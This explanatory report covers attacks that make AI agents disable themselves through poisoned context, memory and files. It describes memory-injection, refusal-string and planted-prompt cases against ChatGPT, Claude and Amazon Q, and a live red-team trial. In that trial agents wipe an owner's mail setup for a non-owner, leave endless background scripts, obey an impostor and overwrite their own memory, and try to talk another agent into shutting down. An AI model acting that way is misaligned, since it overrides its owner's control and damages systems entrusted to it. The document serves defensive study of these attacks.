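# Attacks that make an AI agent disable itself through its own context, memory and files

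## What an agent's working state is and how damage to it lasts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and repeats this until the task ends. Ordinary software called the harness builds the model's input, runs the tools, stores the results and decides whether to call the model again. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are agents built for coding. To get from one step to the next, an agent relies on its working state: the conversation so far, summaries of it, saved notes, files, settings and running processes. Much of that state comes from web pages, emails and program output that nobody has vetted.

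An attacker who gets text into the working state can make the agent serve the attacker's goals, for instance by sending out private data. The attacker can also stop the agent from doing its job by making it loop, refuse requests, use up its budget or delete files it needs. Security engineers call this second kind of attack an availability attack or denial of service, or denial of wallet when it runs up a bill. Because each step starts from what earlier steps stored, either kind of harm can continue long after the attacker has left.

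### One turn of the loop

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to supply everything the model needs each time. At the start of a turn, the harness assembles the context, which is the text for that one call. It includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the earlier conversation, descriptions of the available tools and any saved notes that seem relevant. The model requests an action, such as opening the newest email. The harness runs the tool, adds the resulting text to the conversation and calls the model again with the longer context. The cycle ends when the model gives a final response or the harness stops calling it.

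Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that follows hostile text through agents' memory, write one session $t$ of this loop as

$$\tau_t=(x_t,\,a_{t,1},\,o_{t,1},\,\dots,\,a_{t,K_t},\,o_{t,K_t},\,r_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the user's request, each $a$ is an action, each $o$ is the text that the tool returned, and $r_t$ is the final response. The number of steps $K_t$ has no fixed value, since the agent itself determines how long it works. Anything that sways the model's choices can therefore also sway the length of the run, and with it the cost.

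In this scheme, the attacker's only contribution is a hostile passage $p$ attached to one tool result $o$ in one session. This is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material that the agent reads while working. It succeeds because the model receives a single run of text in which the user's orders and a stranger's email have the same form. Even a failed tool call gives an attacker an opening, because the harness often reports the failure in plain language, whereas an operating system would return an error code.

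### Where one hostile result can remain

When an agent opens an email that ends with a hostile sentence, the harness adds the email to the conversation and sends it to the model again on every later call. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory poisoning, treats this as short-term memory, which has no effect once the session is over. That is true if the user starts a new session, but many harnesses save the transcript so that the user can resume the old one, and resuming brings the sentence back. An attacker could also tamper with the saved file. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote a forged record into saved transcripts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and all three loaded it as a message from the user when the session resumed.

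Long conversations outgrow the context, and the harness then replaces them with a summary, a step that engineers call compaction. The hostile sentence may come through it reworded and cut loose from the email that would have marked it as suspect. According to Dash and colleagues, the prompts that ask for these summaries typically do not require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. An attacker can also influence the timing, because a long tool result fills the context and so brings compaction on. (Compaction can fail in the other direction too, by losing instructions that the user wanted to keep.)

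Long-term memory is the store of notes that a harness brings into later sessions. Dash and colleagues found four ways hostile text can get into it. The text may include an instruction to remember something. The system prompt may contain a standing policy to save whatever looks relevant, and the attacker can write the text to look relevant. The harness may save the output of compaction as a memory. Or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step the attacker inserted. The attacker chooses the stored words only in the first case; in the others, the model decides what to keep.

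Yang and colleagues describe the cycle between sessions with two operators. Before a session, the memory system retrieves notes, $c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$, and afterwards it updates the store, $M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$. A poisoned note can last through this cycle in two ways, which they call persistence and propagation. In persistence, a later session retrieves the original entry. In propagation, the agent acts on the entry, and the record of that action is stored as a second poisoned entry. This can happen even though the benchmark leaves retrieved notes out of each new record to prevent direct copying. Deleting the first bad entry may therefore not be enough to remove the poison.

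The harness loads some files and settings at the start of every session, so they need no retrieval step. A hook, for example, is a script that the harness runs automatically at certain events. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes a case in Claude Code that Cisco researchers found and named MemoryTrap. A developer cloned a repository, let the agent help, and approved its suggestion to install some missing packages. That one approval let the payload reach the agent's memory, its global hook settings and, through the memory, the system prompt. The payload then affected other projects and lasted through reboots. The attack relied on installed software, which gives an attacker more access than a sentence in an email. Anthropic closed the specific path into the system prompt in version 2.1.50 by no longer placing user memories there.

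Finally, damage can last outside the text, in a program that the agent starts because of the hostile sentence. That program can keep running after the conversation has moved on or ended. Li and colleagues found that the task number an agent holds may refer to a wrapper around the process, so the agent reports that it has stopped the process when the process is still running. A scheduled task lasts even longer because it starts the program again.

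The table shows how long each of these lasts on a user's own machine. An agent in a disposable container loses its local files and processes when the container is deleted, but keeps any memory stored on a remote service.

| Where the damage sits | Next turn | New session | Restart of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversation | Survives | Only if the user resumes the old session | Only if the harness saved the transcript and the user resumes it |
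| Summary | Survives, in place of the original text | On resuming, or if the harness files the summary as a memory | Same as for a new session |
| Long-term memory | Survives | Survives, and acts when the memory system retrieves it | Survives |
| File or setting | Survives, though some settings act only at the next start | Survives | Survives |
| Background process | Survives | Often survives, since closing a conversation need not end the process | Ends, unless a schedule or start-up entry launches it again |

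Removing the damage requires either restoring an earlier saved state (rollback) or starting again from a trusted minimal state (reset). Both methods work only if they cover every place where damage remains.

### Steering an agent and stopping it

Security specialists sort harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as authorised people set them. Availability means that the system works when its users need it.

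A poisoned memory can damage either integrity or availability. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that passes off a false instruction, to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address, as the user's preference. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the preference and apply it to every later invoice. That is a failure of integrity that causes a loss of confidentiality. If the email had instead claimed that the user had suspended all invoicing, the agent would store the note by the same route and retrieve it on the same occasions, but it would refuse each request to send an invoice. The attacker would receive no data, and the business would stop billing its customers.

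Researchers have mostly measured the first version. *MemoryDojo* counts an attack as successful when the agent's actions and response in a later session carry out the attacker's objective, which could in principle be "decline every request". But when the benchmark's optimiser searches for stronger payloads, it picks the one with the widest effect that still meets a threshold on utility, so it would presumably reject a payload that wrecked the agent's ordinary work. This threshold suits an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, and it selects against the attacks at issue here. Dash and colleagues likewise list the attacker's aims as lasting manipulation of behaviour, redirected tasks, stolen credentials and misplaced reliance on stored knowledge.

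Convenience is probably another reason. A test can check whether an agent forwarded an invoice, but a refusal or an unfinished task looks much like the failures that agents produce anyway, so an experimenter needs a careful baseline to tell them apart.

The labels also hide some of the overlap. In *MalTool*, a study of malicious tools that users install for their agents, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) sort 13 harmful behaviours by the three properties. They put deleting an agent's memory files under integrity and encrypting those same files under availability. The agent loses its notes in both cases, so the user will find the two hard to tell apart. Searching this literature only for the word "availability" will therefore miss part of the evidence.

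### The agent's own authority

An attacker can do all this without breaking in, and the agent need not intend any harm. Dash and colleagues consider attackers who can only leave text where the agent will come across it. These attackers cannot read or edit the memory store, change the system prompt or pose as the user. The agent itself writes to memory, using permissions that its user gave it for good reasons, and in a later session it reads what it wrote.

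This has long been called the confused deputy problem. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from an open community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, describes the deputy as an agent that has higher privileges than the person making the request and is tricked into using them. The gap is wide for a coding agent, which can usually do whatever the user can, while the sender of an email has no rights on the user's machine.

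Ordinary access control does little to protect an agent's working state. When an agent adds a line to its own notes, the right program is writing to the right file under the right account. Dash and colleagues report that systems typically do not check what the model decides to save before saving it, and keep no robust record of where a stored entry came from (its provenance). In the next session, the agent treats the entry as its own knowledge. A mistake can be saved and reused in the same way, so an agent may damage its working state even without an attacker.

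### How OWASP names these risks

OWASP keeps separate lists of risks for language-model applications and for agents. The 2025 language-model list ranks prompt injection first and unbounded consumption tenth. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers denial of service and denial of wallet, but its scenarios concern an attacker who sends the application oversized, costly or endless requests. An agent that runs up its own bill because of a sentence in a web page is a slightly different case, because the agent makes the excess requests itself.

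*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) came out in December 2025 with 2026 in its full title. Its closest entries to attacks that make an agent disable itself are Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), Tool Misuse (ASI02, which includes agents using legitimate tools destructively), Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) and Cascading Failures (ASI08). Any of these can lead to loss of service, but none of the ten entries is named for it.

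In August 2026 OWASP (2026) released a new list for language models, this time drawing on thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first and unbounded consumption has moved up to sixth. So MemoryTrap-type damage falls under one list and the runaway bill under the other, although a single injected sentence could cause both.

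### What operating systems have and agents lack

Operating system designers faced a version of this problem decades ago. They assumed that any program might be hostile, so they gave each program its own protected area of memory and set quotas on the resources it could use. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in today's agents. Eleven carry over with essentially the same meaning. Another 26 exist but depend on the model behaving well or on a check that another path bypasses; for instance, the file tool may block writes to a folder that the shell can still write to. Fourteen work differently from the original, and 65 are missing, including all six mechanisms for resource accounting and six of the eight for persistent state.

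Most of these verdicts are inferred from documentation and design. The experiments covered 25 mechanisms on three command-line agents, all using one model. Sixteen results matched the analysis, seven made it more precise, and two mechanisms that had seemed to be missing turned out to exist in a weak form. Li and colleagues report no attack success rates, so the map shows which barriers are missing but not how often attacks succeed.

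Li and colleagues treat two of the attacks on agents as forms of older attacks on computers. Poisoning an agent's memory is tampering with unprotected storage, and draining its tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter and bill a model's work, is overloading a machine that has no quotas. A rule in the system prompt can't reliably prevent either attack, because the hostile text reaches the model in the same input and can override the rule. The harness has to enforce the limits from outside the model. To protect stored notes, it can borrow methods that operating systems have developed over decades. Tokens fit the comparison less well because they are both a computing resource and money, and classical quotas weren't designed to stop a program from spending its owner's funds.

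## Public demonstrations that one injected text can disable an assistant

The false note about suspended invoicing in the last section was hypothetical, but much the same attack has worked on a real product. In 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, built a document that made ChatGPT save a false preference and then refuse every question in every new chat. Two later cases involve other parts of an agent's working state. Until Anthropic changed the behaviour in 2026, a test string from its documentation could stop its Claude models, and it kept stopping them as long as it stayed in the conversation. In July 2025 an attacker got a prompt for wiping files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant.

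### The maintenance notice in ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT's memory feature gives the model a tool for saving short notes about the user. In later chats the harness adds those notes to the end of the system prompt, as Rehberger saw when he got the model to print the prompt. A saved note therefore comes before the user's first message, alongside the developer's instructions.

Rehberger described the attack in Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*. The user opens a web page or uploads a document that contains the attacker's text. The text makes the model use its memory tool to save a note that the user likes every question answered with a maintenance notice. The chat shows a small "Memory updated" label that is easy to miss. From then on, the model answers everything with the notice, in both the current chat and new ones.

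The memory feature is meant to save preferences, so this note doesn't look out of place there. The wording may also fool the user, since a maintenance notice suggests an outage at OpenAI, and someone who believes it will wait instead of checking the settings. A user who knows where to look can easily fix the problem by deleting the note from the list of saved memories or turning memory off. Asking the assistant to delete the note would presumably bring up the notice again.

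An attacker can also use this route to erase memories. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, an earlier post on planting memories by prompt injection, Rehberger reported that a simple injected instruction could delete all of a user's memories, and that he had stored dozens of fake ones at once. The injection worked through documents from a connected Google Drive and through uploaded images. Web pages were harder to use because ChatGPT fetched his test page but didn't call the memory tool. He believed OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it, and he found two ways around it. One worked "at least 2-3 times", and he called the other flaky.

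Those remarks are the closest either post comes to a success rate. The demonstration proves that the attack was possible against ChatGPT in 2024. Measuring how often attempts to plant a memory succeed would require controlled experiments, and the demonstration doesn't show whether the same document would work on the current product.

### A safety issue or a security issue

Rehberger reported the memory injection to OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger argued that the problem had nothing to do with model safety, because a stranger's document could add or delete entries in a user's profile, which damaged the integrity of the stored memories and affected every later conversation. He presented the maintenance attack as further evidence, because it showed a loss of availability as well.

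Rehberger has the stronger case under the usual definitions, because somebody without authority changes stored data and the service stops working for its owner. OpenAI may have had a reason to classify the attack differently, but Rehberger wrote that he did not know what that reason was.

The dispute had practical consequences. In June 2024, Rehberger sent OpenAI a version of the attack in which the planted memory made ChatGPT send every message to the attacker's server, hidden in the address of an image. OpenAI released a fix in September. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, it closed the channel that carried the data out, but a website or document could still plant memories. The maintenance attack doesn't send data to anyone, so this fix would not have stopped it.

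OpenAI later restricted memory itself. By September 2025, ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connector (a link to an outside service such as Gmail). In *ZombieAgent*, the security company Radware describes a gap in this rule. A file that the user shared could still make ChatGPT create, change and delete memories. Radware mainly used the gap to steal data, but it also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. It reported the problem on 26 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025. Radware does not say whether the fix stopped files from writing memories or blocked another step of the attack.

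In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate bounty programme for safety problems that do not meet its definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The programme accepts prompt injection by third parties if the attack works at least half the time and makes an agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. A researcher could now submit a new maintenance attack there, but would still have to persuade OpenAI that an agent's refusal to work counts as a harmful action.

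### The string that made Claude refuse

Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that check for violations of its usage policy, alongside its Claude models. When a classifier intervenes, the model's response stops and the harness receives "refusal" as the stop reason. This can happen mid-sentence, and in 2025 it came with no explanation, so developers had to write code to handle it. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* includes a fixed string that always triggered a refusal, so that developers could test this code without writing a forbidden request.

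The trouble was that the string worked wherever it came from. Frichette, in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists the places where an attacker could leave it, including support tickets, wiki pages, program logs and group chats. An agent that read one of these would then get stuck in the following way:

1. The agent fetches a page, and the harness adds the text of the page, with the string in it, to the conversation.
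2. The harness sends the conversation to the model, and the API (the interface through which it calls Claude) returns a refusal.
3. The user types something harmless, or the harness tries again. Either way, the new request consists of the old conversation plus one more message.
4. The string is still in the request, so the API refuses again.

Adding an apology, explanation or new instruction can't help, because the string is still in the conversation. Someone has to remove the string or abandon the conversation.

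Compaction would probably fail too, because the model has to read the old conversation to summarise it. Claude Code once had a fault that worked this way without any attacker. If the model called a tool by a name longer than 200 characters, the name stayed in the history and the API rejected every request that contained it. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code errors, the commands for compacting and resuming the conversation also failed. Version 2.1.281 fixed this by shortening such names when they arrive and when the program loads a saved conversation.

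The string was less reliable in practice than the mechanism suggests. The blogger Aphyr put it on every page of a personal site to keep Claude away, and found that it worked only inside text marked up as computer code. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching a new one, so a newly added string could take days to take effect.

### A live agent on Wikipedia

In March 2026 a Wikipedia editor posted the string on the talk page of TomWikiAssist, a working agent that ran on Claude and had been writing articles in violation of Wikipedia's rules. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the bot fell silent.

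The agent published its own account in clawtom's *The Refusal String Attack* (2026). It ran on a schedule and fetched the talk page on every run, and each time the session ended without an error message. The logs did contain usage policy violations, which wrongly suggested that something the agent was doing was the cause. Removing the Wikipedia task from its goals didn't help, probably because the string was already in the context saved from earlier runs. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then added a filter that replaced the string before it reached the model, and cleared the saved context.

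The agent's account is the only source for the twelve hours and the details of the repair, but outside evidence supports the outline of that account. An editor posted the string again about a week later, and nothing happened. The Wikipedian reports that an editor who looked through the public code found that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. Gizmodo wrote that the killswitch didn't work, which is true of the second attempt.

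Aphyr and the Wikipedia editor were both trying to keep out an unwanted agent, and many people would take their side. The same technique could also be used against an agent doing legitimate work. Frichette points out that a customer of a shared service could put the string in their own sessions to stop an automated compliance check from examining those sessions.

Frichette reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had patched the behaviour and the string no longer caused the refusal. But other text can still set off a classifier. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) described spyware that opened with material about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently to make AI analysis tools refuse to read further. Mistaken refusals can also persist. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that security researchers had to abandon whole sessions because something earlier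 in the conversation made Claude Code refuse.

### What Anthropic tells developers to do

Anthropic was already warning developers in 2025 that refusals would continue unless they removed or changed the refused turn. The current version of *Handle streaming refusals* repeats this advice, adds the option of clearing the whole history, and recommends automating the reset. It no longer lists the test string.

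Removing only the refused turn deletes less of the context, but the harness has to find the text that caused the refusal. In a chat that is usually the user's last message, but in an agent's session it may be one paragraph in a tool result from many steps earlier. Clearing the whole context is then a simpler way to be sure the string is gone, though it also erases the agent's record of the task.

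Refusals are also easy to overlook. The API returns them with the same success code as ordinary answers, so a monitoring system that counts errors will miss them. This fits what happened on Wikipedia, where the scheduled runs seemed to stop for no reason. Anthropic tells developers to count refusals separately, and responses now usually name the policy area that caused the refusal.

Anthropic's newer advice, in *Refusals and fallback*, is to send the refused request to a different Claude model. The API can do this automatically for most current models. For about an hour afterward, it sends later turns of that conversation straight to the substitute, because the original model would predictably decline every turn. According to Anthropic's help pages, switching is on by default for some models in the Claude app, and if a user turns it off, a refusal pauses the conversation until they edit the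 message or choose another model.

Switching to a substitute model keeps the agent working but leaves the offending text in place. The substitute may be less capable, so an attacker who can trigger a classifier might still be able to degrade an agent they can no longer stop outright. Some kinds of refusal also have no recommended substitute, and if the substitute is overloaded, the original refusal stands. The setting does not apply to model calls made inside a tool, so an agent that starts helper agents has to configure each one.

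Every refused request counts against the customer's rate limit, and Anthropic charges for refusals in three policy areas, including biology, even when the model has produced no output. A harness that keeps resending a poisoned conversation could therefore run up charges without getting any work done.

### The planted prompt in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their editor. In July 2025, its version 1.84.0 shipped with an attacker's code inside. According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025), the planted commands were meant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. If the commands had worked, the agent could have lost its own settings and notes too.

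The attacker changed the extension itself instead of relying on the agent to come across a hostile web page. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the project's build system held a GitHub access token with more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included it in the next version. When the user opened the editor, the code ran and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line agent, according to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE.

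That call failed because the code contained a syntax error. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had changed no services or customer environments. AWS first described the incident as an "attempted" code change, but acknowledged in a revised bulletin that the malicious code had reached users. It replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. It also told users to remove the old version, because existing installations still contained the code.

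The incident therefore proves less about agents than its reputation might suggest. An attacker got a destructive prompt into a product that programmers trusted, but because of a typing mistake, no one found out whether the agent would have obeyed it. A few months later, a separate set of problems provided some evidence that safeguards could fail. AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that its coding assistants could run certain commands without asking the user, and that prompt injection could exploit this if the user had a chat open and accessed a malicious file.

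### Where the damage lay and who could repair it

| | ChatGPT maintenance notice | Claude test string | Amazon Q prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A note in long-term memory | The conversation that the harness replays | Code in the installed extension |
| Effect | Every new chat fails | Every later call in the conversation fails | None, because of a syntax error |
| Who can repair it | The user | The user in a chat; the operator of an unattended agent | AWS, and then each user |
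| Repair | Delete the note or turn memory off | Remove the string or clear the history, and filter what the agent reads | Remove version 1.84.0 and install 1.85.0 |
| Does a new session help? | No | Yes, unless it loads the old history or fetches the page again | No |

The ChatGPT and Claude cases each show that the attack is possible, since one success is enough to show that. Neither case includes a count of failed attempts or affected users. Both vendors have since changed the products involved, so anyone assessing a current agent would have to run new tests.

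Every repair required a person to act outside the conversation, by opening a settings page, editing stored history or installing new software. That requirement is less likely to date than the specific steps. The agent could not be relied on to make the repair, since a model that answers everything with a maintenance notice won't help delete the note that causes it. Recovery time depended mostly on how long it took to find the cause. A ChatGPT user could check a readable list of memories, while the operator of the Wikipedia agent had a silent process and a misleading log entry, and needed half a day to find the line of text responsible.

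## A two-week live trial in which agents damaged their own setup

The attacks on ChatGPT, Claude and Amazon Q all used text prepared in advance. In February 2026, researchers found that an attacker may only need to talk to an agent. Their requests to working agents led one to wipe its own mail setup, start programs that would run indefinitely, and announce that it would stop answering people.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. The team looked for individual failures rather than trying to estimate how often agents fail, because one failure under realistic conditions is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

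### Six agents with control of their own files

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a model to chat and email, runs its tools and schedules its tasks. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage. The researchers communicated with the agents by email and on the chat service Discord.

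OpenClaw keeps most of an agent's working state in plain text files. Some hold its operating instructions, persona and a checklist for periodic check-ins, and the harness loads these into the context on every turn. Long-term memory is in MEMORY.md, which loads only in private sessions, and daily logs hold running notes. The agent can rewrite all of these files, including its instructions. *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (Agents of Chaos, 2026), the project's record of edits, counts 707 changes to such files by the agents Ash, Doug and Mira over 22 days, 71 of them to MEMORY.md.

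Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled its machine. The other researchers had no authority over it, but they could send it messages. The system prompt named the owner, but the model had no reliable way to check whether a message came from that person.

In a revised version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is that an agent should not serve several users and that strangers should not have direct access to a channel such as Discord. The researchers had also lifted the default limits on tools and given the agents unrestricted use of the command line. The trial therefore tested what happens when people ignore the security advice, as some owners will. A careful installation should be harder to damage.

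### The mail client that Ash wiped

Natalie Shapira, who was not Ash's owner, sent Ash a made-up password by email and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash agreed, then mentioned on Discord that a secret existed. Shapira asked Ash to delete the email.

Ash's mail program had no delete command. Ash offered several ways around this, including that Shapira delete the message from her own sent folder, and warned that resetting the account would remove every email. Shapira asked for the reset. Ash looked for other options, then returned to the reset as the "nuclear" option. After Shapira approved it, Ash asked once more and then ran it.

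The reset destroyed the mail setup on Ash's machine without deleting the email. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Ash's owner, Chris Wendler, could still see the message in the mailbox on Proton's website. Parts of the original paper overstate the damage by describing it as the loss of a mail server, though the provider's copy was unaffected.

Shapira could fairly ask for her own message to be deleted, but the mail setup belonged to Wendler. Ash asked for confirmation before doing something drastic, a safeguard many designers would recommend, but it asked the wrong person. A confirmation step protects the owner only if the harness sends them the question.

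Wendler had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The first installation had been slow because Ash could not register an account alone, its browser tool did not work with Proton's site, and the team needed a second AI assistant to find command-line tools that worked. The next day, Ash published a post saying that nuclear options work. If Ash had read that post in a later session as a record of success, it would have had no reason to check the mailbox.

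### Four attempts to start a loop

The loop experiments began after a false alarm. Ash and Flux seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. The researchers then tried to cause a real loop using only Discord messages from a non-owner.

They first asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, waited at increasing intervals for about three minutes, and then stopped.

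The second request contained a trap, because Ash was to write the time of its last check into its check-in file, HEARTBEAT.md, and also monitor that file, so each check would change the file. Ash started two shell scripts in the background, one to update the file and one to watch it, with no stopping condition, and announced that setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

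In this case the model ended its turn normally, but the scripts it had started kept looping without further model calls. A limit on the agent's steps would not have caught them. Clearing the conversation would not stop them either, and would remove the agent's most direct record of having started them. Someone with access to the machine has to find the scripts and end them. OpenClaw also loads HEARTBEAT.md on every turn, so the script updating that file was presumably rewriting part of Ash's own input.

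For the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to discuss their projects. Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare it with the supposed copy's. Ash diagnosed the mistake correctly but did not intervene. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.

A researcher set up a relay between two agents, Ash and Flux, in which each had to answer the other's messages and add a new question. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating, and Flux scheduled a recurring job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

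According to the revised paper by Shapira and colleagues, this exchange lasted about one hour on 8 February, and then the agents stopped their own relay jobs. The original version reported that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The revision corrects the duration and gives no token count. On the project's website, *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira (2026) describes how Wendler had an AI coding tool check the case studies against the session logs, which is probably how the error was found. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey published in May, repeats both of the original figures.

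A nine-day loop that ended only when the owner stepped in would suggest that agents can't get out of such exchanges, but according to the correction, these two got out without help. Even the original figure works out at under 7,000 tokens a day, which is small for agents whose harness resends several instruction files on every turn. Controlled experiments on loop attacks are a better source of evidence for runaway bills.

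The background scripts and the recurring job are the stronger finding because they turned a passing request into a lasting change on the owner's server. This kind of fault can occur without an attacker. When an owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to messages it had already answered because it had no stopping condition. Restricting it to unread messages fixed the problem.

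### Ten large emails

Shapira asked Doug and Mira, separately, to remember all their conversations with her. Each agent created a file for her and added to it after every exchange. Their owner measured their storage use and saw it grow, but neither agent told him about its file. Shapira then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 MB. After the tenth, the owner confirmed that the mail server had stopped providing service.

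Two separate effects make up what Shapira and colleagues present as one case. The memory files grew because the agents accepted a standing order from someone with no authority to give one. The mail server failed because somebody sent it large attachments, which can also happen to a mailbox that no agent uses. Ten such attachments total about 100 MB, or 0.5% of each agent's 20 GB of storage, so a full disk is an unlikely cause. The researchers do not say which limit the emails hit or how the owner restored service.

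The memory files could have damaged the agents, but nobody let a file grow until something broke. Shapira stopped when the mail failed, because email was her only way to reach the agents in this test. She could have continued by asking an agent to delete the emails and keep the notes, but the team did not try this.

### Guilt as a way to switch an agent off

Ash had posted to Discord and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an account of its first week, naming six researchers without asking them. One of them, Alex, complained in the public Discord channel that this violated privacy. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name.

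Alex rejected that offer and every later one as too little. Under this pressure, Ash showed Alex the whole document and deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from MEMORY.md and its daily logs. It offered to delete MEMORY.md altogether but then withdrew the offer as disproportionate, and Alex accused it of lying. When Alex told it to leave the server, Ash agreed and said it would stop responding to other users, who had not been involved in the dispute.

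The outage was incomplete because Ash kept replying whenever someone new addressed it, even though it declared over a dozen times that it was done responding. It could not mute itself, and only a server administrator could remove it. Alex treated its continued presence as further harm. Ash did firmly refuse one demand, which was to delete MEMORY.md in exchange for forgiveness, even after another agent argued that it could lose its memory without losing its identity.

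Alex could reasonably ask Ash to take down Alex's name, but that did not entitle Alex to decide what happened to the notes on the other five researchers or whether Ash served anyone else. Ash accepted the complaint about the name as grounds for a series of further demands that were not justified.

Wendler ended the episode with one message, telling Ash that the server was its own and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash, which had spent more than an hour promising to leave, replied that it would stay. The repair was quick because the promise existed only in the conversation, where an instruction from the owner could override it, but the message did not restore the deleted notes.

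Shapira and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made Ash easy to exploit in this way. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by making the same demands without the emotional language. They also point out that even an agent with perfect judgment would have failed here, because the harness gave it no way to mute itself.

### Why the deleted names came back

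Meanwhile, a second researcher caught Ash in an apparent lie. Ash had said the record was gone, but in a private conversation it acknowledged knowing Alex.

Ash did remove the names from its files, but they were still in the conversation history of the session already under way. Deleting a line from MEMORY.md only changes what the harness loads from that file afterwards. Ash explained this accurately, though the explanation sounded like an excuse.

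At least one more copy of the names existed. When Alex asked to inspect MEMORY.md, Ash offered a "diff" from the version-control program Git, which lists the lines that an edit has removed. Git needs an earlier version of the file to produce that list, so the names must still have been in its history. OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save important information to its files shortly before compaction. If the session had run long enough, the agent could have copied the names from the conversation back into memory at that point.

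The same thing would happen with an attacker's note. If an owner deleted the note from a memory file while the session was still open, the agent would still be using the copy in its context.

### An impostor, a shared rulebook and a silent provider

The most complete damage to an agent's files occurred after a researcher impersonated the agent's owner by changing their Discord display name to "Chris". In a channel where the researcher had already made suspicious requests, the agent, Ash, compared the account's permanent ID with the owner's and refused to comply. The researcher then opened a new private channel with no message history. There, Ash accepted the name and began to prepare a system shutdown. It also overwrote the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, took a new name and reassigned administrator access.

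Agents of Chaos lists two full rewrites of MEMORY.md, ten minutes apart, in its edit record for the attack session. In the second, the agent is called Amber. The name Ash returned only in a separate recovery session, which has no recorded rewrite of MEMORY.md. An agent may therefore get its name back while its memory file still contains the attacker's version, though the record does not settle whether that happened here. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but other services may not offer an equally stable ID.

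Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in memory. The researcher could edit the linked document at any time, and later added "holidays" that called for odd or harmful behaviour. On one holiday, Ash emailed Flux to try to manipulate it into shutting down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. The original paper says that Ash readily followed the holiday instructions. The revised version reports that Ash refused about half the time, and that the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until Ash gave in. Deleting the memory entry may be enough to cut an agent off from such a document, but someone who inspected only the memory file would see just a web address.

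Quinn had an outage that nobody on the server caused. Its replies broke off with an "unknown error" when they touched on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. When a researcher asked for help debugging the error, Quinn returned to the same subject and broke off again. This resembles the Claude refusals, except that the error gave no hint of its cause.

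### Requests that the agents turned down

The agents also resisted many attempts to misuse them. Ash rejected more than 14 variants of injected commands, including encoded text, instructions inside an image and fake administrator tags. It also refused to forge the sender of an email. Jarvis refused to edit stored mail records directly, although it had just given away private data from the same mailbox.

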